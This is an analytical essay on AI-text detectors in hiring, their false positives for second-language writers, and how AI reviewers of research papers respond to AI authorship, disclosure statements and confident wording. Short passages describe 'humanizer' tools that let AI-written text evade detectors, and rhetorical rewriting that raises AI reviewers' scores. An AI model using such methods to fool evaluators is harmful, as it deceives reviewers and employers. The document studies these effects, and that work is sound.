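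An arbitrary screening rule also does more harm when many employers use it. An applicant rejected for an odd reason by one employer has always been able to try another. Becker argued that biased employers would lose out to competitors, who could hire the good people they rejected, but this fails if the competitors use the same screener. Suppose Ruth applies to ten employers whose screeners each have a 50% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in a thousand. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same error each time, that chance is 50%. In 2022, the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued about automated decisions generally that an arbitrary rule may be harmless in one firm but becomes a serious wrong when it shuts the same people out everywhere.

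Hardly anyone argues that AI authors are themselves owed fair treatment. Laurito and colleagues worry only about people. Some philosophers, notably Long, Sebo and colleagues in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), think that AI systems may soon have interests that matter, but their concern is whether such systems can be harmed, not whether their writing is judged fairly. Even Stephen Thaler, who tried to register a picture in the United States with his machine as its author, wanted the copyright for himself. An appeals court ruled against him in 2025. When Tom loses a job because a screener marks down his CV, the chatbot loses nothing. Fairness to the AI would be a more serious question if it applied for work for itself and had something at stake.

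### Who gets flagged

Any penalty for AI use falls on the people identified as users, and an employer that doesn't trust disclosures will probably use a detector.

Detectors have a reputation for treating second-language writers unfairly, largely because of an early experiment. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors flagged 61% of them as AI-generated, but they made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. Liang's doctoral thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), adds that 89 of the 91 essays were flagged by at least one detector, and 18 by all seven. Those 18 were especially easy for a language model to predict. Writers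 with a limited vocabulary, like language models, tend to choose common words.

The best commercial detectors now do much better on unaided human writing. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,992 human texts, including 192 CVs. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions on 495 passages by well-known writers. Isley and colleagues counted how many applicants from before ChatGPT their detectors flagged. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested abstracts from 2013 to 2015, then tested them again after a model had edited them.

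| Share flagged as AI | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human CVs (Jabarian and Imas) | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Human blogs, fiction and science (Epoch AI) | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Applicants before ChatGPT (Isley and colleagues) | 0.3% | 0.8% | not tested |
| Human abstracts (Karr and colleagues) | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| The same abstracts after AI editing (Karr and colleagues) | 64% | 38% | not tested |

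A detector that made no mistakes on 495 passages, for a measured error rate of 0%, could still have a true rate as high as about 0.6%. Jabarian and Imas also tuned each detector's threshold on the same texts they tested, which makes the results look better than they would on new texts.

Not every detector is this good. Park and colleagues tested 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts by non-native speakers, and the share of pre-ChatGPT texts wrongly flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. Some of that spread comes from applying one cut-off to very different scoring systems. But a human editor's corrections made some detectors rate the texts as more likely to be machine-written and others as less likely, so the detectors were clearly responding to more than who wrote the text. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

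Asking an ordinary chatbot to spot AI text looks like a bad idea. When Karr and colleagues tried GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model, it flagged 47% of the old human-written abstracts as AI text. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell by almost half after another model lightly polished the articles.

### Ten thousand applicants

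Even a low error rate affects many people when a screener handles a lot of applications. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 2,000 of them use AI. A detector that catches 90% of the AI users flags 1,800 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 8,000, that adds 80 people, and about 4% of its flags are wrong. If it wrongly flags 5% of them, that adds 400 people, and about 18% of its flags are wrong.

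A detector that wrongly flags 1% of human-written texts would reject 4.9% of applicants who didn't use AI if each submitted five texts, the errors were independent, and one flag was enough for rejection. Flags are also less reliable when few applicants use AI. If only 200 of the 10,000 applicants had used AI and each submitted one text, the same detector would correctly flag 180 people and wrongly flag 98.

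Jabarian and Imas recommend that employers first choose a "policy cap", the largest share of innocent people they are willing to accuse, and then set the detector's threshold to stay within it. With a cap of 0.5%, the detector could wrongly flag at most 40 of the 8,000. In the researchers' tests, only Pangram could meet a cap that low and still catch most AI text.

A detector can stay under a cap on its overall false-positive rate and still wrongly flag one group far more often than others. Suppose that 1,600 of the 8,000 applicants write in a second language, and that the detector wrongly flags 3% of them but only 0.5% of everyone else. That makes 48 second-language writers and 32 others. The overall rate is still 1%, but second-language writers receive 60% of the false flags despite being a fifth of the applicants.

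How unevenly today's detectors make errors across groups depends on which one an employer buys. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) found that errors by GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT fell disproportionately on non-native speakers and on certain academic fields. Isley and colleagues tested newer software and found no sign of extra false positives among international applicants or people who had taken an English test.

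There is little evidence on other groups. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) compared Reddit posts from forums for autistic people with posts from general forums. An AI detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the posts from the general forums. The difference was statistically significant, but the detector dates from 2019, and the researchers could only guess which writers were autistic.

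### Edited text

Tom wrote his own CV and had a chatbot improve it, and most of the reassuring error rates don't cover that case. The AI-edited abstracts in Karr and colleagues' study are closer to it. Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%, and both flagged a larger share when the original was from 2023 to 2025. These flags are false accusations if the employer allows AI editing. If the employer forbids any AI editing, the flags are correct, but the detectors miss many of the edited abstracts.

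Suppose that of the 2,000 AI users, 1,500 polished their own drafts, which the employer allows, and 500 had a chatbot write everything, which the employer forbids. At the rates Karr and colleagues found for Pangram on the older abstracts, the detector would flag about 960 of the first group and 485 of the second. About two-thirds of the people it flagged would have followed the rules. These rates come from abstracts, not CVs. The model was also instructed to improve the prose and make it sound more human, so using AI only to correct a few spelling mistakes would presumably cause fewer flags.

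The 500 who broke the rule could also evade detection easily. After Karr and colleagues ran the AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to evade detectors, Pangram and GPTZero flagged at most 4% of them. If the 500 did the same, the detector would catch about 20 of them and still flag 960 people who had done nothing wrong. In Jabarian and Imas's test a year earlier, Pangram had still caught most text from a different humanizer, so this result may change as both kinds of software improve. Applicants may not need a humanizer at all. When Epoch AI showed models five passages by an author and asked for something in the same style, the three detectors missed between 10% and 18% of the results.

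A detector that could tell AI editing from full generation would solve part of this problem. *MixDetect* (2026) reports a score of 0.916, where 1 is perfect, for sorting texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) describes a simpler classifier that recognised 89% of AI-generated texts but mistook 32% of AI-edited ones for human. Pangram and GPTZero already have a "mixed" verdict for texts that are partly AI-written. But GPTZero's false positives on individual essays rose about tenfold when Isley and colleagues counted "mixed" as AI use and also accepted its less confident verdicts, so an employer that wants to catch light AI use will accuse more people like Ruth.

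Karr and colleagues conclude that a flag should never be enough on its own, and that institutions should also look at drafts, revision histories and the writer's own account of the work. That is much fairer than automatic rejection, but people who did write their own text still have to prove it. Ruth may have typed her CV in one evening and saved it once, leaving her no drafts to show.

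## Should AI reviewers of research papers ignore AI authorship?

An AI reviewer should give a research paper the same score whoever or whatever wrote it, but editors still have good reason to ask how the authors used AI. Nearly every machine learning paper is now produced with some help from AI. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues read the AI-use statements of 160 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and found no authors who said they had not used AI.

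Three recent studies seem to disagree about how AI reviewers respond to AI authorship, but they varied different things, so all three can be right. One found that AI reviewers favour machine-written papers, the second attributed most of the apparent favouritism to something else, and the third found that the reviewers penalise some papers that disclose AI use.

### Machine-written rivals for 100 real papers

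In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR and gave each paper's keywords to a research agent built on two DeepSeek models. The agent searched the literature, chose an idea, planned experiments and wrote a paper on the same topic. In a 2026 revision of the study, three newer models reviewed both sets of papers. A paper counted as accepted if its scores averaged at least 6 out of 10.

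| AI reviewer | Human papers, average | Machine papers, average | Human papers accepted | Machine papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 47% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 49% | 71% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 47% | 71% |

The score gaps are only 0.14 to 0.33 points, but so many papers fell close to the acceptance threshold that Gemini's 0.14-point gap came with 24 more acceptances.

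Thirteen people with graduate training in computer science then compared some of the pairs without knowing who had written which paper. They preferred the human paper in 57% of judgements and the machine paper in 33%. This is weak evidence against the AI reviewers, because the experts saw only the 15 pairs in which the AI reviewers' scores most favoured the machine paper. Every reviewer makes mistakes, and many of them will be among its most lopsided scores. The experts might have agreed with the models more often on the other 85 pairs. The sample was also small, with two judgements per pair giving 17 votes for the human paper, 10 for the machine paper and three ties. Tossing a coin would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

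A more serious problem is that the agent predicted the results of the machine papers' experiments instead of running them, which would have cost too much. Li and colleagues capped each predicted improvement at the size of the improvement in the matching human paper, so the agent couldn't win by predicting large gains. But a paper that reports experiments nobody ran has very little merit as research, however good its idea. The AI reviewers scored such papers higher than real ones, and they could hardly have told from the text alone that the experiments hadn't been run.

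The comparison doesn't isolate a preference for machine-like prose, because the papers in each pair also had different ideas, methods and results. A smaller test in the same study comes closer by having a model rewrite human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the reported results. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 once the model had polished 40% of the text. Some of that increase may be a fair reward for clearer writing.

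### Leniency that looks like favouritism

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, studied real conferences, where the reviewers were people and some of them had used AI to write their reviews. They collected more than 125,000 pairs of a paper and a review from ICLR and two other machine-learning conferences. They then estimated from word frequencies how much of each text came from a language model, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. At ICLR in 2024 and 2025, the average ratings were:

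| | Unaided review | AI-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews were kinder to both kinds of paper, but kinder to the AI-assisted ones by an extra 0.38 points. Statisticians call this extra amount an *interaction*, because it appears only when both the paper and the review involve AI. Sharma and colleagues estimated it with the equation

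rating = β₀ + β₁*P* + β₂*R* + β₃(*P* × *R*) + an adjustment for subject area

where *P* is 1 if the paper is AI-assisted and *R* is 1 if the review is. β₂ is how much an AI-assisted review adds to a human paper's rating, and β₃ is how much more it adds to an AI-assisted paper's. The estimate of β₃ was +0.376, and chance is very unlikely to explain it.

Even so, the interaction doesn't necessarily mean that anyone favoured AI-assisted papers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI-assisted reviews add half a point to every weak paper and nothing to a good one, whoever wrote it. If 80% of AI-assisted papers and 40% of human papers are weak, AI-assisted papers gain 0.4 points on average and human papers gain 0.2. The equation would then give an interaction of 0.2, even though the reviewers treated equally good papers alike.

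The ICLR data look much like this. The researchers set aside one human review of each paper and used its score to measure the paper's quality. For papers that scored 3 or less, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than unaided ones, and the gap shrank to zero for better papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest.

Comparing reviews of the same paper removes the effect of differences between papers. Among the 10,945 papers with both kinds of review, scores in the AI-assisted reviews were on average 0.34 points higher for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 points higher for human-written ones. The difference between these two figures, about 0.1 points, is roughly a quarter of the original estimate and not quite statistically significant. When the researchers also grouped the papers by quality, no group showed a significant difference.

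We probably can't conclude that the favouritism is zero. The strongest group contained only 29 AI-assisted papers, and when the researchers ran their equation on each group separately, the interaction was still about 0.5 for middling papers. But most of the headline figure seems to come from leniency towards weak papers.

Fully automated reviews are even more lenient. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review a sample of ICLR 2025 papers, and it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7. It scored AI-assisted papers 2.2 points higher than human reviewers did, and other papers 1.6 points higher. This gap too can arise without favouritism, because a reviewer that gives every paper 6.5 adds 1.5 points to a paper that people scored 5, and 2.5 points to one they scored 4.

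Leniency can't explain why the AI reviewers in *LLM-REVal* scored machine papers above human ones. But a research agent wrote the machine papers in full, whereas people wrote, or at least chose to submit, the AI-assisted papers at ICLR. An AI reviewer could overrate the agent's papers and still show little favouritism towards a researcher's paper that a chatbot had edited.

### Changing only the AI-use statement

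Neither study tested what happens when a paper discloses AI use. Leysen and colleagues tested this on 150 ICLR 2027 submissions. They changed only each paper's AI-use section, inserting one of up to nine statements. The mildest said that the authors had used no AI. Others disclosed AI help with writing, code or the research itself. A stronger one said that an AI research agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the text, while the authors reviewed each step. The most extreme said that AI had done everything. Six AI reviewers then produced 23,652 reviews.

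When papers carried a statement that AI had helped with writing, code or research, no reviewer's average rating differed significantly from its average for the same papers with the no-AI statement. The differences ranged from −0.07 to +0.13 points on a ten-point scale, and the data make a penalty of much more than 0.2 points unlikely.

With the research-agent statement, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Jev (a model that returns probabilities instead of text) rated papers significantly lower. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

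All six reviewers marked papers down when the statement said that AI had done everything. The penalty ranged from 0.22 points to 4.12, with the largest from Gemini 3.8 Flash when it gave only a rating. When it had to write a review first, its penalty fell to 0.51, perhaps because writing about the paper made it focus more on the contents. The statement that AI had done everything was also the only one admitting AI use that didn't say the authors took responsibility for the paper, so the reviewers may have been reacting partly to that.

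#### How many papers would a penalty reject?

To find out whether such penalties matter, Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference in which a single AI reviewer decides which papers get in. They ranked the 150 papers by one review each, with every paper carrying the no-AI statement, and accepted the top 27.4%, ICLR's acceptance rate in 2026. Then they switched one accepted paper at a time to the research-agent statement, and it was reviewed again. The paper lost its place if the new review put it below the best rejected paper.

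AI reviewers are inconsistent, so a second review would reject some accepted papers even if nothing changed. The researchers measured this by giving each accepted paper a second review with the no-AI statement, and subtracted those rejections. The table shows the remaining rejections for the reviewers that penalised research agents.

| AI reviewer | Average change in rating | Extra share of accepted papers rejected |
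|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5, rating only | −0.19 | 18 points |
| Sonnet 5.5, after writing a review | −0.13 | 10 points |
| Argon, rating only | −0.48 | 16 points |
| Argon, after writing a review | −0.32 | 8 points |
| Jev, most likely rating | −0.11 | 13 points |
| Jev, average of its probabilities | −0.44 | 77 points |

All but the second of these effects were statistically significant. The size of the penalty does not reliably predict how many papers lose their places. Argon's penalty was more than twice Sonnet's but displaced slightly fewer papers.

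Jev's two rows come from the same reviews. Its most likely rating must be one of the six levels on the form, and mild doubt often leaves that level unchanged. The average rating, weighted by Jev's probabilities, can fall between levels, so even mild doubt can lower it. Many accepted papers were just above the cut-off, where a small drop could mean rejection. No conference form allows ratings between levels, but an organiser might use them to break ties, which would turn a slight suspicion of research agents into something close to a ban.

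These figures are at the upper end of what to expect at a real conference, because several reviewers and a senior reviewer decide there. The simulation assumes that only one paper discloses an agent. If every paper disclosed one and lost the same number of points, the ranking would stay the same. The study tested only one wording for each level of AI use, and its research-agent statement was blunter than most real ones, which tend to say that AI "assisted". It included no OpenAI model and ran the models with little reasoning. For now, the study is good evidence that some AI reviewers penalise papers that disclose a research agent, but weak evidence of how a particular conference's AI reviewer would behave.

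### Confident wording and second-language wording

An AI reviewer could ignore the disclosure and still reward the kind of prose that a chatbot produces. In *Style Over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) examined two features of wording that AI editing can change. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR papers in several ways, with instructions to keep the science intact. The versions included a pair that resembled native and non-native English and a pair that sounded confident or cautious. Six AI reviewers scored each version separately.

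Five of the six reviewers preferred native-sounding English slightly more often than the alternative, but none of the differences was statistically significant. To check that their method could detect such a bias, the researchers told three of the reviewers to give weight to linguistic style, and those reviewers then clearly preferred the native-sounding versions.

This is encouraging for second-language authors, but the experiment has a large limitation. The non-native versions it tested had a narrower vocabulary and plainer sentences, but were grammatical and fit to publish. Real drafts by these authors may contain mistakes that make them harder to follow, and the experiment doesn't show how AI reviewers treat those.

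Confidence mattered much more. All six reviewers preferred the confident version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers, the cautious version higher for 6%, and the two equally for the rest. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, it would have accepted the confident version but not the cautious one for 21% of papers, and the reverse for 3%.

Most of this is a penalty for hedging with words such as "may" and "appears". All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the original papers, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. The cautious versions were also extreme, with 13.6 hedges per thousand words compared with 1.5 in the originals. A paper that says its method "may" improve accuracy claims less than one that says it does, so a reviewer could reasonably see a smaller contribution. But both versions contained the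 same evidence, and a reviewer who scores the bolder one higher gives authors a reason to overstate.

In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect when they had two models rewrite 120 ICLR papers in six ways. Drawing more attention to a paper's favourable comparisons raised its overall score by 0.29 points on average, and playing them down lowered it by 0.30. Using more sophisticated vocabulary and sentences changed it by only 0.02. When asked to make all six improvements at once, Claude Opus 4.8 raised scores substantially and GPT-5.5 hardly at all. The models could also revise tables and how the paper presented its results, so some of the changes may have gone beyond wording.

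Both studies compared one machine-rewritten version with another, so they don't measure whether AI reviewers prefer machine writing to human writing. They suggest that fancy prose does little to help a paper with an AI reviewer, but that having a chatbot remove the author's doubts and play up the best numbers may help a good deal.

### What the rules protect

ICLR, ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and arXiv (the main preprint site for physics, mathematics and computer science) have introduced rules about AI. These rules mostly hold people responsible for the work or limit how much of it others have to read. None of them tells reviewers to mark a paper down because AI helped with it.

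ICLR's rules are mainly about accountability. From 2027, every paper must contain a section on how its authors used AI. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* lists the tasks that authors must disclose, including forming hypotheses, designing experiments, implementing methods, helping with proofs and interpreting results. It only recommends disclosing the use of AI to draft parts of the paper or edit it for readability. The rule is therefore more about who did the research than who wrote the sentences, which seems the right emphasis. Oddly, though, translation is on the compulsory list, so an author who writes in Chinese and has a chatbot translate must disclose it, while one who has a chatbot draft a section in English need not.

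Authors remain responsible for everything in the paper, and ICLR may reject it without review if a language model has introduced a serious falsehood. Similarly, arXiv may suspend authors for a year if there is "incontrovertible" evidence that they posted unchecked output from a language model, CERN Courier (2026) reports. Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. The penalty is for failing to check the text, and someone who invented references without a chatbot would deserve much the same treatment.

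arXiv and many journals bar naming an AI as an author, and this rule also concerns accountability. One of the journals, Academy Review, explains that AI tools "cannot take responsibility, declare conflicts of interest, or be accountable for work". The rule restricts the list of authors, not the text. At arXiv, the people who sign a paper answer for its contents however they produced them, so a reviewer can apply the rule and still score the paper without regard to who wrote it.

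If a research agent did most of the work, the bar may result in the people named as authors receiving credit for things they didn't do. A compulsory AI-use section is the natural remedy. One reason ICLR gave for its 2026 disclosure rule was that authors must acknowledge all contributions to the research.

arXiv's cap on submissions is about workload. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit two papers a month. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv explains that people could once write only so many papers, and that AI has removed that limit. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost double the number two years earlier, and they generated nearly 9,000 requests for help from its staff and volunteer moderators.

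The cap applies to everyone, whether or not they use AI, so it needs no detector and gives nobody a reason to hide AI use. But it also ignores quality, so an author with five good papers has to wait while one with two bad papers does not. Rejected papers count towards the limit too. Avasthi (2026) objects that the speed of publication now depends on how much time volunteers have, even though AI tools let some researchers get from a question to a result in days. The objection is fair, but it doesn't solve the shortage of moderators, and Boboris describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and procedures.

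#### Rules for reviewers

In May 2026, Fichtl and colleagues looked up the policies on reviewers' use of AI at 63 AI conferences and 48 leading medical journals. About half of the conferences allowed limited use of AI, 21% banned it and 27% had no policy. Among the journals, 58% banned it. Only one conference and one journal ran AI reviews themselves.

ICML tried two policies at once in 2026. Policy A banned the use of language models in reviewing. Policy B let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper's strengths and weaknesses. Authors could insist on Policy A, and did so for 29% of papers.

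Sharma and colleagues had warned that this arrangement could let in more weak AI-assisted papers, since AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak work. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned the policies to some of the papers and reviewers to test their effect. The acceptance rates under the two policies were 27.0% and 26.5%, and the average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews under Policy B were a little longer.

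The experiment shows that the choice of policy hardly mattered on average. It is less informative about AI use itself, because many reviewers broke the rules. In a later survey, 22.5% of those under Policy A admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under Policy B admitted using one in a way the policy forbade. The detector Pangram classed only 52% of the Policy A reviews as human-written, compared with 37% under Policy B. An average over all papers could also hide a benefit to the weak AI-assisted papers that worried Sharma and colleagues.

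ICLR is trying to preserve human judgement in another way. Its *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires reviewers who use AI on a review to submit the assessment they first wrote themselves and their exchanges with the model. Senior organisers can then check whether the AI changed the verdict or only the English. This protects merit more directly than a ban that a fifth of reviewers admit to breaking, though a dishonest reviewer could have a chatbot write the first assessment too.

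### Should the AI reviewer see the disclosure?

Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences keep requiring the AI-use statement but consider not showing it to an AI reviewer. They compare withholding the statement to double-blind review, in which reviewers don't know who wrote the paper. They argue that a reviewer should judge the data itself and not rate a paper lower because a master's student collected it.

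The comparison is good but limited, because reviewers usually don't see enough of the data to judge it. If research agents make up or botch results more often than students do, a statement that an agent ran the experiments is relevant evidence.

It matters how the reviewer uses that evidence. The AI reviewers in Leysen and colleagues' experiment had no code or data to check, and those that were suspicious of the research agent simply lowered the rating, so a careful author lost as much as a careless one would have. This also penalizes honesty about the kind of AI use that editors most need to know about. Disclosure is already patchy. The same paper cites an estimate that in early 2025, journals published about 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it.

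It would be better for the AI reviewer to score the paper without the statement, and for the organisers to read the statement afterwards when deciding which results to check. The score would change only if a check found a problem. In the terms used for job applications, the conference would ignore AI use when judging merit but not in triage. It should also check some papers that disclose little or nothing, or authors could avoid the checks by disclosing less.

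A conference that runs its own AI reviewer can easily keep the statement from it, because the statement has its own section, which software can remove. This is harder when human reviewers upload papers to their own chatbots, since the file includes the statement. ICLR already collects some of the same information in its submission form, so it could keep all of it there until the scores are in. ICML similarly never tells reviewers which of its two policies a paper's authors chose, so reviewers can't hold the choice against the authors.

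Removing the statement wouldn't stop AI reviewers from rewarding confident wording, and papers may mention AI use elsewhere. In a few cases, the reviewers in the experiment noticed that the rest of the paper didn't match the inserted statement.

A conference worried about experiments that nobody ran should also ask for the code and the records of each run, because the checks depend on them. ICLR requires authors to say whether AI implemented their methods, but its author guidelines only encourage them to submit the code, and reviewers don't have to look at it.

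## Should AI hiring tools ignore AI-written applications?

An AI hiring tool should ignore who wrote a CV, because the employer can check the facts in it. But it should consider who did a work sample, unless the job allows AI, because the sample is meant to show what the applicant can do. It is harder to decide how the tool should treat cover letters, because a good one used to show that the applicant had put effort into applying for a particular job, and AI can now write one in seconds.

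The best field evidence comes from human employers, so it is a better guide to what each document can reveal than to how an AI screener reads it.

### CVs

If polished wording misled employers, people who had help with their CVs would turn out to be worse hires. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) tested this on a large online marketplace for freelance work. In June and July 2021, 480,948 people signed up and reached the page where they write a profile, which serves as their CV. A random half had software that underlined mistakes and clumsy phrases and suggested corrections. It couldn't write whole paragraphs, so it gave less help than Tom's chatbot.

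Among the 194,700 non-empty profiles the marketplace approved, the software cut errors by about 5% and raised the share of people who found work within a month from 3.09% to 3.34%, an 8% increase (margin of error 3% to 13%). People with the software didn't send more applications or ask for more money, so the difference seems to come from how employers responded to the profiles.

Employers then privately rated the people they had hired, giving an average of 8.63 out of 10 to those without the software and 8.56 to those with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. They were equally likely to rehire people from either group. Wiles and colleagues conclude that clearer writing helped employers see what applicants could do, and that the software hadn't hidden a useful warning sign.

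The ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the people who found work with the software would have found it anyway. With an 8% increase, only about one hire in 14 was an extra one. Wiles and colleagues give a formula for the average rating of those extra hires:

*r*ₘ = (*r*ₜ(1 + *τ*) − *r*꜀) / *τ*

Here *r*ₜ and *r*꜀ are the average ratings with and without the software, and *τ* is the increase in hiring. With the less rounded averages of 8.556 and 8.633, and *τ* = 0.08, the extra hires' average rating is about 7.6, one point below the others'. The uncertainty is at least two points either way, so the extra hires may have been just as good or much worse. A gap of 2.4 points or more is unlikely, according to the researchers' own simulation.

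The trial is good evidence that help with wording didn't noticeably worsen employers' choices overall, but it can't show that the extra people were as good as the rest. It also included too few writers to show whether the result holds for writing jobs, and two of the researchers were consultants to the marketplace. For a sales job like the one Ruth and Tom want, the trial supports ignoring help with wording, but it has no bearing on a chatbot that makes up a sales record.

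A hiring tool can also wrongly reward fluent wording when the facts are missing. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (July 2026) describes the campaign group's tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria. The group posted ten identical adverts for a technologist and applied to each with the same CV, then did the same for a legal officer. The platforms gave identical CVs different scores, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to decide whether an applicant was interviewed or rejected.

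The group then applied with CVs that ChatGPT had written using the language of the job adverts. Both platforms tended to score these above the human-written CVs, although the ChatGPT versions didn't name employers or universities.

This was a small investigation, covering two kinds of job. Sending the same CV ten times shows how steady a platform's scores are, but it tests only one CV. ChatGPT had also reused the adverts' wording, so the platforms may have been rewarding matching keywords, in which case a person who copied phrases from the advert would have gained too. Xu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence of a preference for machine-like prose itself.

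Nobody can check a job at an unnamed firm, so a tool that prefers a CV listing one is failing at the main thing it should do with a CV, whatever the cause. Telling the tool to ignore AI use wouldn't fix this. The bias audits that New York City requires wouldn't reveal it either, because they compare applicants by sex and race. The employer could instead require a named firm, dates and a contact for every job. That wouldn't count against Tom, as long as his chatbot had left those details in.

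### Cover letters

Before ChatGPT, employers could learn something about an applicant from a letter written for a particular job. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs that employers posted on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. Those jobs attracted 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short proposal much like a cover letter.

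The researchers had a language model grade about 1.6 million of the proposals on nine questions. Five were about fit with the job, such as whether the applicant had read the advert and understood the task. The other four were about general quality, including relevant experience and clear English. The questions about fit counted double, and a proposal scored zero on all five if it nearly duplicated another by the same applicant. Total scores could range from 0 to 18.

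| | Before ChatGPT | March to July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a typical (one standard deviation) rise in score | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star result for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | none detectable |

The average bid before ChatGPT was about $150, so a $26 advantage was substantial. Employers paid for fit with the job. The questions about general quality had no detectable effect on whom they hired.

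They had good reason to value it. In the site's logs, applicants took an average of 88 seconds between opening an advert and applying. The same applicant's proposals scored higher when they took longer, and applicants who took longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some subscribers a tool that writes their proposals. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 points on average, and those that took longer tended to score lower, so a well-tailored proposal was no longer a sign that someone had spent time on it.

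Galdin and Silbert also estimated who would lose if employers could learn nothing from written proposals. They built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT, then simulated it with employers seeing only prices and visible records such as reputation on the site. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often, and wages fell by 5%. Employers ended up about as well off, because lower prices made up for weaker hires. Able workers did worse partly because they tended to have higher costs, so they couldn't match the lowest bids.

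These losses are simulated, and the simulation goes further than the market had by 2024, when employers still gave proposals some weight. The researchers inferred each worker's ability from the price and the effort put into the proposal. Visible records explained only about 3% of the differences in ability, but this is less surprising because the measure of ability came largely from the proposals. The observed changes in the table are firmer evidence than the 19% and 14%.

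The marketplace trial and the Freelancer.com study can both be right. The software in the trial tidied up a profile that applicants used for every job, while each proposal in the Freelancer.com study was written for one job. Correct spelling may be a poor guide to whether a programmer will finish the work, even if spending two minutes reading the advert is a useful one.

A screener that could identify letters written without AI could still get useful information from them. People who wrote the 2024 proposals without the site's tool still scored higher when they took longer. But employers can't see who used the tool, and even if the site told them, applicants could use ChatGPT instead. A hiring tool that can't identify which letters were written with AI should give a well-tailored letter little weight, whether or not AI wrote it.

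If the employer wants to know how interested Ruth is, it needs a sign of interest that a chatbot can't mass-produce. The American Economic Association lets each economist looking for a first academic job send a signal of special interest to no more than two employers. The signal works because it is scarce, and the quality of the prose hardly matters.

### Essays and work samples

The closest parallel to an employer's writing test is the master's programme that Isley and colleagues studied, where staff marked down essays they suspected of being AI-written. In the 2023 and 2024 admissions cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission. Adjusting for other differences between applicants reduced that gap to the 1.5 points mentioned earlier. When the researchers also held essay quality constant, the gap rose to 2.6 points per essay, or about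 6 points for the typical AI user, because the AI-written essays were better on average, which had partly offset the penalty.

The 2.6-point figure comes closer to measuring a penalty for AI use itself, but it is harder to trust because it compares someone who reached a certain standard with AI to someone who reached it alone. The person who worked alone may well be the stronger candidate in ways the researchers' measures missed, and the staff may have noticed.

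The staff's suspicions were often wrong, and the programme overhauled its admissions process after seeing the results. Employers that set tests for applicants to do at home can't easily tell who did them either. Policy Horizons Canada (2025), a government foresight unit, warns that take-home writing tests may no longer be useful. One cheap response is to ask people not to use AI. Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, tried this with thousands of real applicants who were taking a standardised test. In 2024, fewer than 3% admitted to using generative AI. By 2025 the figure was over 23%, and a warning that AI was prohibited and that answers might be reviewed brought it down to about 10%, according to Dobson (2026), in *What’s an effective way to curb genAI use by job candidates?*

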